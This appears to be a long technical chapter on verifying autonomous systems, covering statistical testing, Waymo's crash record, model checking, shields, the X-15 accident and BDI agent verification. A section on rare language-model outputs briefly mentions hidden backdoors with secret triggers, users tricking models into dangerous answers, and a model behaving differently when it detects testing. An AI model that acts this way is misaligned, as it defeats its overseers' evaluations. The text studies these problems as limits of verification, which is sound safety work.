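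This calculation assumes independent tests, which a careless tester can easily overcount. If the robot's camera takes 30 frames per second, 3,000 frames cover only 100 seconds and perhaps two pipes. In an extreme case, 1,000 photographs might show only ten pipes, 100 times each, with nearly identical results for each pipe. That amounts to ten independent tests, and the upper bound is about 26 percent instead of 0.3 percent. (The rule of three gives 30 percent because it is less accurate for small numbers of tests.) Retraining the network also restarts the count, because the earlier successes belong to an older version.

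### The driverless-car record

The largest test of this kind is happening on public roads. Practitioners whom Song and colleagues interviewed thought that millions of kilometres of driving might establish a car's safety statistically, but that nobody could feasibly complete them within years, and that rare errors might still go undetected. Waymo's taxis in American cities have since gone much further, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

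Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published differences and percentages imply roughly these totals:

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

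Three serious crashes, against 58 expected for human drivers, is strong evidence of a large reduction. A long-run average between about 0.6 and 8.8 could plausibly produce three crashes, so the true reduction is probably between 85 and 99 percent if the human figure is right. The reductions differ by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against 169 expected.

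The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, reached similar results with a smaller sample. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles and finds an injury crash rate 81 percent lower than that of human drivers. The rate of police-reportable crashes was 68 percent lower overall and 76 percent lower in Phoenix, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo has to report even minor contact to the federal regulator, while people don't report every scrape to the police. *Rise of the machines* explains that the researchers therefore read each account of a driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Waymo supplied the mileage for its own cars, so the study was not fully independent of the company.

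The comparison has limits. None of the cities gets much snow, so the record provides no evidence about driving in snow. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo could not adjust for time of day because the data on human mileage are annual averages. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, which makes it a fair measure of current road safety but a low standard for a machine. The 271.3 million miles span a series of software releases, so only some of those miles are direct evidence about the current release.

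Waymo says that these figures do not establish whether its cars are safe enough, which it decides before each release using other evidence. It had to use other evidence for the first release, because no such record existed before a car had driven without anyone at the wheel.

Even this record is short by aviation's standards. At an average of 20 miles an hour, 271.3 million miles take about 14 million hours, which is less than half a percent of the 3 billion that the rule of three requires for a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. If a given kind of accident had never happened in those miles, the upper bound on its rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, close to the US road death rate of a little over one per 100 million. So even with no deaths, the largest driverless record in the world would be only just long enough to suggest a death rate no worse than that of human drivers.

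### When conditions change

A mismatch between tests and use can make a record badly misleading. Suppose the crack detector errs on 1 percent of photographs by day and 20 percent at dusk, and 5 percent of the test photographs show dusk. Its overall error rate in the test is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

The operators then move half the inspections to dusk, when the site is quieter. The error rate becomes

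0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%

The detector makes more than five times as many errors, although nobody has changed it and its error rate has not risen at either time of day. Testing it on more photographs in the original proportions would only have made the operators' estimate of 1.95 percent more precise.

Testers can address this by reporting the error rate for each condition separately, so that anyone can recalculate the overall rate when the mix of conditions changes. The result is less precise when a condition has few test cases. In a test set of 2,000 photographs, only 100 would show dusk. If the system made 20 errors on those, a 95 percent interval for the dusk error rate would run from about 13 to 29 percent, and the overall error rate after the change of schedule could be from 7 to 15 percent. A tester who expected the change could have narrowed this range by photographing more pipes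 at dusk.

Recalculation doesn't help with conditions missing from the test set, such as fog or a new type of pipe coating. It also doesn't help if the rates within a condition change, for instance because the site installs different lamps. People can also change how they behave around a machine. Dalrymple and colleagues mention evidence that human drivers may become more aggressive towards autonomous vehicles once they are used to them, which would make an earlier safety record a poor guide. They advise developers of powerful AI to assume that conditions will shift, because such AI is likely to create unprecedented situations.

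### Getting more from each test

Random sampling wastes most tests on cases the system handles easily. Testers can use several more efficient methods, but each depends on its own assumption.

One way to test a learned system is to search for failures. A tester can start with a photograph that the detector classifies correctly but with a low confidence score, then change the lighting or camera angle step by step in whichever direction lowers the score. This can uncover in minutes a mistake that would appear once in a million random photographs, but it doesn't show how often the mistake will occur in use. Ten failures from a search may all come from an angle that the robot's camera never reaches. If a search finds nothing, the tester may have looked in the wrong places, as ChatGPT's evaluators discovered.

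Measuring scenario coverage shows which conditions have not been tested. Suppose testers list four kinds of lighting, five surfaces, four camera angles and three crack widths, which makes 240 combinations. If they can't test them all, 20 well-chosen photographs are enough to include every pair of values, such as every surface under every kind of lighting. These will reveal any fault that appears whenever two particular values occur together. They can miss a fault that appears only when three values combine, such as a detector failing on rusty pipes at dusk from a steep angle. The list may also omit a relevant condition. Song and colleagues report that engineers do not know how to define a scenario that includes every relevant element. Simulation has the same weakness, however many scenes the software generates.

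Importance sampling combines deliberate selection with an estimate of frequency. Testers choose difficult cases more often than they occur in use, then give each result a smaller weight to compensate. Suppose wet pipes at dusk make up 1 in 1,000 photographs in use. The testers use 1,000 of these photographs and 1,000 ordinary ones, and find 100 errors on the wet pipes and none on the others. The estimated error rate in use is

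0.001 × 10% + 0.999 × 0% = 0.01%

or 1 in 10,000. A random sample of 2,000 photographs would probably have contained no errors at all.

The estimate depends on the testers being right about where the errors are. They found no errors in the 1,000 ordinary photographs, but the error rate for that group could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, which is 30 times the whole estimate. A single error among them would have raised the estimate from 0.01 to about 0.11 percent. Importance sampling therefore gives precise figures for known weaknesses but can badly underestimate the danger from unknown ones.

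Testers can also start from prior evidence, such as experience with similar systems. Suppose this experience makes them 90 percent sure that a component is free of a certain fault, and a component with the fault fails on average once in 1,000 uses. A faulty component would survive 3,000 uses about 5 percent of the time. After 3,000 uses without a failure, the probability of the fault therefore drops from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent. If the fault caused a failure only once in a million uses, the same record would leave the probability at just under 10 percent. For very rare failures, nearly all the confidence has to come from the prior evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anybody had enough to justify a claim of ultra-high reliability.

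Knowledge of a system's structure can reduce the number of tests too. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of two redundant components that each fail at most once in n occasions. If they fail independently, they fail together at most once in n². Suppose the robot detects people with both a camera and a heat sensor, and each misses 1 person in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors should miss the same person only once in a million times, and testers can establish this with thousands of trials instead of millions. But if thick steam blinds both sensors on 1 occasion in 2,000, they fail together 500 times as often as calculated. Butler and Finelli raised this problem for programs that several teams write separately. Showing that failures are independent at such low rates takes as much testing as showing the low rate directly.

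### Rare outputs of language models

Rare failures matter in large language models because so many people use them. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million, a test of 10,000 queries will miss the problem 99 percent of the time. But a service that handles 100 million queries a day will give about 100 dangerous answers daily.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, 2024) compares ways of estimating such small probabilities. The tests used very small models, with up to four layers, and random inputs from exactly specified distributions. Each method had to estimate how often a model would output a particular word fragment next, when the true probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The methods could run the model only about 65,000 times. With so few runs, random sampling usually finds no one-in-a-million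 outputs and returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton obtained the true figures by running the models about 4 billion times, which would take far too much computation for a large model.

One group of methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects the estimate for having favoured them. The other group, which needed no examples of the rare output, recorded the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs, fitted a probability distribution to them, and calculated how much of the distribution lay in the region that would produce the output. Both groups did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

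Importance sampling fails if the search never finds an input that triggers the output. Dalrymple and colleagues cite research showing that somebody could plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger) that is cryptographically hard to detect. No efficient search would find the trigger. The other approach needs no search, but it relies on the fitted distribution being right far outside the range of the data.

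Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tested larger models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each query, they estimated the probability of a bad answer instead of just recording whether one occurred. They could calculate the probability of a specific piece of text without waiting for the model to produce it, because the model assigns a probability to each successive word fragment. If a harmful phrase consists of three fragments with probabilities of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, the model will produce it on average once in 2,000 attempts. The researchers found that the highest probabilities in a set of queries rise predictably as the set grows, so they could extend the trend to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. Their forecasts covered behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis, for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

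These forecasts assume that the queries in use come from the same mixture as those in the test. People trying to extract a dangerous answer break this assumption by choosing their queries deliberately, and a new way of tricking the model can spread to thousands of users within a day. A model that can tell when it is being tested may also make the forecasts wrong, by behaving differently in use than it did in the test.

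## Verifying systems that adapt through feedback and reinforcement learning

Physics provides equations for how a robot moves, unlike for what cracks look like. Engineers of feedback systems can therefore sometimes prove that errors die out, instead of estimating from tests how often they persist.

### Proving that errors die out

Suppose the inspection robot's body leans x degrees from upright, and its controller corrects the lean once per step. Without a correction, the lean would grow by a factor a. The controller subtracts k times the current lean, so

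x(t + 1) = ax(t) − kx(t) = (a − k)x(t)

The factor a depends on the load and the ground, and the engineer knows only that it lies between 1.0 and 1.4. The designer has set the gain, k, to 0.8. Then a − k lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so at most 60 percent of the lean remains after each step. After ten steps, a lean of 2 degrees shrinks to at most about 0.01 degrees.

A Lyapunov function makes this argument general. It is a function V that equals zero in the desired state, is positive everywhere else and falls at every step. Here V(x) = x² works, because

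V(x(t + 1)) = (a − k)²V(x(t)) ≤ 0.36 V(x(t))

The engineer only needs to check a single step from every possible state, without following the robot through any particular walk. For a robot with many joints, the hard part is finding a suitable V, which often resembles the system's energy.

If a is really 1.9, perhaps because somebody mounted a heavy camera on a mast, then a − k is 1.1 and the lean grows by 10 percent at each step, from 2 degrees to more than 5 in ten steps. The proof is correct, but only for values of a up to 1.4.

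An adaptive controller deals with this by changing k during operation. If it measures a growing lean and raises k to 1.5, a − k drops to 0.4 and the robot recovers. But too much gain is also dangerous. With a at 1.0 and k at 2.1, a − k is −1.1, so the robot overcorrects and leans further each time, alternating sides.

The motors can also correct only so much lean per step. If they can correct at most 1 degree per step and a is 1.4, a lean of 2 degrees shrinks to 2.8 − 1 = 1.8, but a lean of 3 degrees grows to 4.2 − 1 = 3.2. A proof that accounts for this limit therefore holds only for leans below 2.5 degrees, whatever k the controller chooses.

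### The X-15 accident

Excessive gain and limited actuators contributed to the loss of an X-15, an American rocket plane, and the death of its pilot, Michael Adams, on 15 November 1967. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

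The X-15 flew so high that its control surfaces had almost no air to push against, then descended into dense air where small movements had large effects. The adaptive controller raised its gain until the system began to oscillate slightly, and lowered it when the oscillation grew too large. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), this worked without accurate advance knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. The controller flew 65 times, and NASA considered it better than the fixed-gain systems on the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere.

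Its weakness was that the control surfaces could move at no more than 26 degrees per second. A large command could saturate the electronics and mask the small oscillations that the controller used to set its gain. The gain then rose too high. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so saturation in pitch could leave no roll control. On two flights, this briefly made the aircraft uncontrollable in roll.

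In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the last flight. One minute after launch, arcing in the motor of an experimental probe disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Ground control had signs of trouble but kept telling Adams that the flight looked good. The aircraft drifted sideways and entered a spin. It came out of the spin upside down in a steep dive, and seven seconds later the adaptive controller began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

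Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical disturbance started the accident and that the controller's oscillations produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. They also blame the managers for not requiring environmental testing of the probe. They think the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had aborted the mission, and that Adams would probably have prevented the oscillations if he had disengaged the controller.

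*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, simulates the accident by representing the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 percent loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The original controller lost control of the aircraft. A modern adaptive controller, whose stability proof allows for actuator limits, recovered and completed the manoeuvre.

They conclude that all of the programme's roughly 200 flights would have been safe with a modern controller, but their evidence does not support so broad a claim. They designed the new controller knowing what had gone wrong, and their simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the pilot's recovery from the spin. Their proof covers the kinds of fault they put into the model, which a designer in the 1960s would have had to think of beforehand.

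### A reward is not a specification

Reinforcement learning adjusts a system's policy, the rule for choosing an action in each situation, to increase the expected total reward. Developers write the reward themselves, so they may mistake it for the requirement.

Suppose the robot may fall on at most 1 percent of missions. The developers give it 1 point for each pipe it inspects and deduct 20 points for a fall. A careful policy inspects 10 pipes per mission on average and falls on 0.1 percent of missions. A fast policy inspects 12 and falls on 5 percent. Their expected rewards are

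careful: 10 − 0.001 × 20 = 9.98

fast: 12 − 0.05 × 20 = 11

Learning therefore favours the fast policy, which breaks the requirement. The careful policy earns a higher expected reward only if the penalty exceeds about 41 points. But if the penalty exceeds 10,000 points, its expected reward turns negative, and the best policy is to stand still. Developers can't calculate either threshold until they know which policies are possible and how often each one falls.

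Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, makes the same point in general terms. A reward can trade collisions off against progress, but it cannot enforce a limit on their probability. A logic with probabilities can state the limit directly:

P≥0.99 (¬fallen U finished)

The operator U means "until", so the formula requires the robot to finish its mission without falling first, with a probability of at least 99 percent. A robot that stands still fails this requirement because it never finishes.

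### Calculating a policy's failure probability

To check such a requirement, an engineer describes the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every next state after each action. A fixed policy picks one action per state, which reduces the MDP to a Markov chain, where the next state depends only on the current state and chance. A computer can then calculate the probability of failure.

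Suppose the robot slips on 1 step in 1,000. After a slip it can widen its stance, in which case it falls 1 time in 10, or keep walking, in which case it falls 4 times in 10. If the policy always widens the stance, the chance of a fall is 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 per step. Let F(n) be the probability of falling within n steps. Then

F(0) = 0

F(n) = 0.0001 + 0.9999 × F(n − 1)

For 1,000 steps this gives 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5 percent. A policy that always kept walking would have a 33 percent probability of falling. A probabilistic model checker solves such equations for all states of a chain simultaneously.

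The engineer doesn't need to understand the policy to verify it. Gross used a tool that runs a policy network in every reachable state to see which action it picks, then passes the resulting chain to the model checker Storm. Language models had written the weights of these small networks directly, without training. In 18 runs, with two language models and three simulated environments, every policy achieved the best probability that any policy could.

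Storm's answer covers the whole model and is exact apart from a small numerical error. However, Storm has to visit every reachable state, so state explosion limits this method, as it does ordinary model checking.

Statistical model checking avoids the problem by simulating random runs and counting failures. To be at least 95 percent sure that the estimated failure probability is within 1 percentage point of the model's true figure, an engineer needs at most

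ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,445

independent runs, however many states the model has. This precision is useless if the requirement allows one failure in a million. Simulation also cannot settle requirements without a time limit. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, point out that successful sample runs cannot rule out a run that goes on forever without reaching its goal.

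### When the model is wrong

All these figures depend on the probabilities in the model. If a wet floor makes the robot slip on 5 steps in 1,000 instead of 1, the chance of a fall rises from 0.0001 to 0.0005 per step. Over 1,000 steps the failure probability is then

1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

instead of 9.5 percent. An engineer would have to watch tens of thousands of steps to tell the two rates apart reliably.

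Fisher considers evidence from probabilistic models weak because every such model of a real environment is wrong, often very wrong, and nobody knows by how much.

One response is to replace each estimated probability with a range. Suppose the robot fell twice in 20,000 trial steps. The best single estimate is 0.0001 per step, but the 95 percent upper bound is about 6.3/20,000, or 0.000315, which gives a failure probability of 27 percent over 1,000 steps. An interval MDP contains such a range for each uncertain transition, and the model checker assumes the worst values within the ranges. Storm supports these models, as the tutorial *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) proves that if the ranges contain the true environment with 95 percent confidence, then with at least the same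 confidence a policy designed for the worst case performs at least as well in reality as calculated.

Giving each probability a separate range can be too pessimistic. If the robot crosses 50 stretches of the same floor, its grip is likely to be similar on all of them, but an interval model allows it to be poor on one and excellent on the next. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) instead calculates the probabilities from shared quantities, such as grip. Data from one stretch then also narrow the ranges for the others, and the paper's results were substantially tighter than those from separate ranges.

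Another reply is Bayesian learning, which combines prior knowledge with observations. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, agree that single estimates are unreliable, because errors in them can grow as they pass through the model. For regular events, their method builds on a standard formula. If an expert's estimate λ₀ is worth t₀ steps of observation, and the robot then falls n times in t steps, the updated rate is

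(t₀λ₀ + n) / (t₀ + t)

Suppose one expert estimates 0.0001 falls per step and another 0.0003, and each estimate carries the same weight as 10,000 observed steps. After 2 falls in 20,000 steps, the updated rates are 0.0001 and 0.000167, so the failure probability over 1,000 steps is between 9.5 and 15 percent. This range reflects the experts' remaining disagreement but doesn't show how far off both might be. The same two falls were compatible with a failure probability of 27 percent.

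Zhao and colleagues' method for events that have never happened requires only partial knowledge. Suppose engineers are 90 percent sure that an arm fails less than once per 1,000 hours, and can say nothing about the other 10 percent. Before any operating data is collected, the expected failure rate has no upper limit, because the rate could be arbitrarily high in that other 10 percent. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the method puts the expected rate between zero and about 1.04 failures per 1,000 hours. A robot can repeat the calculation as it works. Zhao and colleagues applied the method to an underwater robot that inspects and repairs infrastructure.

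These methods answer part of Fisher's objection by showing how wrong a model may be because of limited data. But the range that the engineer derived from the dry floor ends at 0.000315, below the wet floor's rate of 0.0005. Updating the model during the mission helps only after the robot has slipped often enough to reveal the change. No range helps if the model omits a possibility, such as an open hatch in the floor.

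### Reachability analysis and certificates

Reachability analysis uses no probabilities. It calculates a set that contains every state the system could reach, then checks that the set contains no unsafe state. In the example of the leaning robot, suppose uneven ground can add up to 0.1 degrees of lean at each step. If the lean is at most r now, it is at most 0.6r + 0.1 after the next step. Starting from 1 degree, the bounds are

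1, 0.7, 0.52, 0.41, …

and they approach 0.25. The robot therefore never leans more than 1 degree, whatever the ground does within the assumed limits.

If a neural network controls the robot, the tool must bound the network's output over a set of states, much as verifiers do for images. Any overestimate carries over, because each step starts from the set calculated in the previous one. If loose bounds turned the factor of 0.6 into 1.1, the calculated set would grow without limit even though the real robot remained stable.

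Engineers can limit this growth by looking only a short way ahead and repeating the calculation during operation. Farrell and colleagues describe a pipe-following underwater robot whose developers used such online reachability analysis to allow for uncertainty about the environment.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour. It distinguishes reachability checks, which cover one planned trajectory at a time, from certificates, which cover all trajectories. Both depend on the robot's estimate of its own state and on assumptions about how it moves. If the robot is 20 centimetres from where its software places it, the check may prove that the wrong path is clear.

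A Lyapunov function is one kind of certificate. Another is the ranking supermartingale, which engineers can use when chance affects the outcome. It is a function that is never negative and falls by at least a fixed amount on average at every step until the system reaches its target. Suppose a robot returning to its charger moves a metre closer with a probability of 80 percent and slides a metre back otherwise. Its distance from the charger falls by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 metres per step on average. Distance is therefore a valid certificate, which proves that the robot reaches the charger with probability 1 and that, from 12 metres away, it takes at most 20 steps on average.

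For complicated policies, a neural network can learn V. One program trains a candidate V, another searches for states where it doesn't decrease as required, and each such state becomes a new training example. When the search proves that no such state exists, V is a valid certificate regardless of how the network learned it.

This procedure assumes that the engineer knows the transition probabilities. Akshay and colleagues proved that if the engineer can only take samples, the size of the problem sets no limit on how many are needed. In their example, a system stays where it is almost every time and moves to the target with a tiny probability ε. Until a sample includes that move, the data look the same as data from a system that can never reach the target. By the rule of three, a 95 percent chance of seeing the move takes about 3/ε samples. Since the engineer doesn't know ε, no number of samples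 is certain to be enough. Checking a certificate that someone else supplies is just as hard.

The guarantee becomes possible if the engineer knows a minimum for every nonzero probability. Akshay and colleagues then learn a model from samples and calculate the expected number of steps to the target from each state. They prove that this function is also a valid certificate for the real system if the model is accurate enough. In their experiments, the certificates often remained valid when the model was less accurate than the proof requires, so the accuracy condition is often stricter than necessary. But the method still depends on knowing the minimum probabilities, and Fisher doubts that anyone has that kind of knowledge about a real industrial site.

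### Shields

A shield restricts a policy to actions that satisfy a safety requirement. Engineers can then verify the shield instead of the policy, which is particularly useful while a robot is still learning and trying actions at random.

If every action carries some risk, the shield can keep a risk budget. Suppose a mission may end in a fall with a probability of at most 1 percent, and crossing a wet stretch of floor carries a risk of up to 0.6 percent. After the first crossing, the remaining budget b must satisfy

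0.006 + 0.994b ≤ 0.01

so b is about 0.4 percent. The shield then blocks a second crossing, and the robot has to take a dry route. The calculation also has to look ahead, because a robot in mid-stride can't simply refuse to put its foot down. The shield must block any action that leads to a state from which no sufficiently safe continuation exists.

A shield that relies on single estimates of risk can allow more risk than its limit. If the estimate from a few trials is 0.3 percent per crossing, the shield allows three crossings. If the true risk is 0.6 percent, three crossings carry a risk of 1.8 percent, almost twice the limit.

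Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build shields from learned probability ranges and assume the worst probability in each range. They prove, under mild assumptions, that the shield allows every policy that is safe throughout the ranges and no others. If the ranges contain the true probabilities with 95 percent confidence, the safety guarantee holds with the same confidence. Their experiments confirmed that shields based on single estimates can fail to meet the safety requirement. Policies using their shields met it and earned more reward as additional samples narrowed the ranges.

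The methods for adaptive systems differ in what their results establish:

| Method | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function | Errors shrink from every state covered | Proof, if the real system lies within the assumed bounds |
| Reachability analysis | A set containing every reachable state | Sound approximation, under the same condition |
| Certificate checked against known probabilities | The system reaches its target with probability 1 | Proof about the model |
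| Probabilistic model checking | The failure probability of the model | Exact for the model, apart from numerical error, but its inputs are often estimates |
| Statistical model checking | The share of simulated runs that fail | Statistical estimate, even for the model |
| Interval model or a shield based on one | The worst case within learned ranges | Sound calculation from estimated ranges, so it holds only with their confidence |

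### Systems that go on learning after release

A system that learns after release may respond differently to an input it handled correctly in testing. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016), in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, argue that such a system may in practice have no "end of test phase", and recommend recertifying it periodically. They compare the process to driver licensing, which allows people to drive only certain vehicles. A drone, for example, might first be licensed for light winds over flat ground, then for strong winds or obstacles but not both, and finally for general use.

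Some evidence remains valid after the walking controller is updated, such as a proof about the emergency stop that doesn't rely on any assumptions about the controller. Evidence about the controller itself no longer holds, even if the update looks like an improvement. In one of Gross's runs, the language model edited a policy to match a set of known optimal actions more closely. Agreement rose to 98.4 percent, but the policy no longer met its safety requirement. The model checker detected this, and the language model repaired the policy after one round of feedback.

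The simplest response is to verify each new version before it takes control. If that takes too long, engineers can limit the updates to a range instead. For the leaning robot, with a between 1.0 and 1.4, any k from 0.5 to 1.9 keeps a − k between −0.9 and 0.9. The lean then shrinks by at least 10 percent per step, even if the robot picks a different k every time, as long as the motors can supply the correction. One proof covers every k in that range, but the robot can't use a better setting outside it.

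Engineers can also limit the risk of an update by measuring how often the new policy would act differently from the old one. Suppose the old policy fails on at most 1 percent of missions, and the new one would act differently at some point in 2 percent of the old policy's missions. Under the same conditions, the two policies behave identically in the other 98 percent. The new policy therefore fails on at most 3 percent of missions, even if every changed mission ends in failure. Both percentages usually come from samples, so the 3 percent limit is also an estimate.

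The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a related method for medical devices. It normally reviews significant changes to a device before the manufacturer can introduce them. A manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended modifications, the procedure for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the procedure.

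For example, a plan for software that detects bleeding on brain scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners, if each new version finds at least 95 percent of the bleeds in a separate test set. Extending the software from adults to children would fall outside this plan and need its own review.

Such a plan moves part of the regulator's attention from individual versions to the procedure that produces them. It resembles the bounded updates for the robot, but here the limit is usually a test result instead of a proof, and a pass becomes weaker evidence as more versions are tested. Suppose an inadequate version has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer tests 20 such versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. A sound procedure therefore needs fresh test cases and a pass mark that becomes stricter as the number of attempts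 grows.

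## Verifying agents whose goals and plans are written down

The inspection robot's agent decides whether to walk to the next pipe or back to the charger, while its walking controller decides where to put each foot. A programmer wrote down what the agent can believe, which goals it can have and which plans serve each goal. An engineer can therefore check the agent's reasons as well as its actions, which is rarely possible with a neural network.

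### How a rational agent decides

Researchers call a program of this kind a rational agent. Most follow the BDI model, named after beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief is a statement the program has stored about itself or its surroundings, and it may be wrong. A desire is a long-term goal, and an intention is a goal the agent is pursuing with a plan it has selected. These terms are metaphors and don't imply the program has a mind.

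In each cycle, the agent reads its sensors and messages and updates its beliefs. A new belief or goal can trigger a plan if the plan's guard, a condition on the agent's beliefs and goals, is true. The agent then picks an intention to work on and carries out the next step of its plan.

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* gives a simple example. After an earthquake, one robot searches for a survivor and sends the location to a second robot, which clears rubble. The message gives the second robot a belief about where the survivor is, and this belief triggers the goal of freeing them. The robot has four plans for that goal:

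| Guard | Steps |
|---|---|
| It does not believe that it has reached the survivor or that the rubble is clear | Move to the survivor, then record having arrived |
| It believes that it has arrived, but not that the rubble is clear | Lift rubble |
| It believes that it has arrived and the rubble is clear, but not that it is holding the survivor | Lift the survivor |
| It believes that it is holding the survivor | Record that the survivor is free |

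The robot keeps choosing from these plans until it believes the survivor is free, so the programmer doesn't have to fix in advance how many times it lifts rubble.

### Checking the reasons for a choice

Fisher argues that engineers care about what ordinary software does and when, but often also need to know why an autonomous system chose one action over another. An explicit agent makes this feasible because its choices depend on a small number of beliefs. Once the rubble-clearing robot has the survivor's location, only three yes-or-no beliefs matter: whether it has arrived, whether the rubble is clear and whether it is holding the survivor. The agent represents every situation as one of the eight combinations of these beliefs, so an engineer can check all its choices without describing the rubble itself.

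The formulas need some new symbols. B p means that the agent believes p, I p that it intends to achieve p, and A p that it does p. G now stands for a goal, so □ replaces it for "always", and ◇ replaces F for "eventually". The usual safety requirement, □¬bad, means that nothing bad ever happens. For an agent it becomes □B¬bad, meaning that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. Fisher adds a rule about intentions:

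B(p ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ ¬I p

If the agent believes that achieving p will eventually lead to something bad, it must not intend p.

The order of the symbols matters because B¬obstacle means the agent believes the path is free, while ¬B obstacle means only that it does not believe there is an obstacle. If the scanner's cable comes loose, the agent may have no belief either way. A plan with the guard ¬B obstacle would then send the robot forward, while one with the guard B¬obstacle would keep it waiting. For safety requirements, an engineer usually wants B¬obstacle.

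Fisher gives two reasons for verifying choices instead of outcomes. First, nobody has an exact model of the real world, so nobody can prove what an action will lead to. Second, we judge people in much the same way, considering their behaviour safe if they took account of the information they had and competently made the safest choice they could see. Verification can then distinguish a robot that causes harm by accident from one that chose an option it believed to be dangerous.

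After an accident, engineers can use this distinction to decide whether to repair the plans or the sensors, though it matters less to anyone the robot injured. The comparison with people is also incomplete, because a pilot must pass an eyesight test as well as know the rules. Fisher accepts that a second analysis must establish how accurate and reliable the agent's beliefs are.

### What the model checker runs

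Fisher and colleagues write their agents in Gwendolen, a programming language for BDI agents, and check them with AJPF, a model checker that executes the agent program itself instead of a separate model. Gwendolen's interpreter is written in Java, and AJPF runs it on a special Java virtual machine that can return to an earlier point in the execution and try a different continuation.

This check leaves out the sensors, motors and surroundings. The engineer reads the code to find which perceptions and messages can reach the agent, then writes a small substitute environment that supplies them at random. AJPF follows every possible result of each random choice, including, for example, a branch where the searching robot sees a human and one where it doesn't. It checks the formula along every branch and returns any run that violates it.

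Each symbol has an exact meaning in the program. B p is true if p follows from the agent's stored beliefs. A p is true if p was the agent's latest action in its environment. I p is true if p is one of the agent's goals and the agent has selected a plan for it. An agent can therefore satisfy a formula about intentions even if its plan cannot work.

For the searching robot, the researchers proved that

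□(B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty))

so it never believes that it can leave unless it believes that it has found the human or that the area is empty. They also proved that a robot that never believes it sees a human will eventually believe that it has visited all nine squares of a three-by-three grid.

These results concern the robot's beliefs, but assumptions about the world can extend them to what the robot actually does. Suppose the sensors register a human exactly when the robot is in the same square, the robot is always right about which square it is in, and the human stays still. If the robot never saw the human, it would correctly believe that it had visited all nine squares. One of those squares contains the human, so the sensors would have registered them. This is a contradiction, so the robot must find the human. The argument fails if the human can move, because they might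 crawl into a square the robot has already searched.

### An aircraft and the Rules of the Air

When a manufacturer certifies an ordinary aircraft, it can assume that a qualified pilot will fly it. If there is no pilot on board, it must show that the software makes acceptable decisions. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), Webster, Fisher and colleagues tested whether model checking could supply some of this evidence. They wrote a Gwendolen agent that uses 44 plans to taxi, take off, avoid other aircraft and land, then checked its decisions against three of the British Rules of the Air, the regulations that human pilots follow.

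Under one of these rules, two aircraft that approach each other head-on, with a danger of collision, must both turn right. The formula that Fisher gives for the agent is

□(B objectIsApproaching ⇒ B direction(right))

AJPF confirmed that the agent satisfies the formula. The proof doesn't cover whether the sensors detect the other aircraft, whether they correctly identify it as approaching head-on, or whether the unmanned aircraft actually turns right. If a control surface jams, the formula still holds as long as the agent believes the aircraft is heading right. Fisher leaves checking the control system to mathematical analysis and simulation, and checking the hardware to tests in real environments.

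Another of the three rules requires an aircraft near an aerodrome to make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise. Webster and colleagues chose it partly because it can conflict with the head-on rule. If an aircraft is turning near an aerodrome when another approaches head-on, one rule sends it left and the other right. In a simpler model of the aircraft, the researchers avoided the conflict by applying the left-turn formula only when no object was approaching. The version that Fisher gives for the agent lacks this exception:

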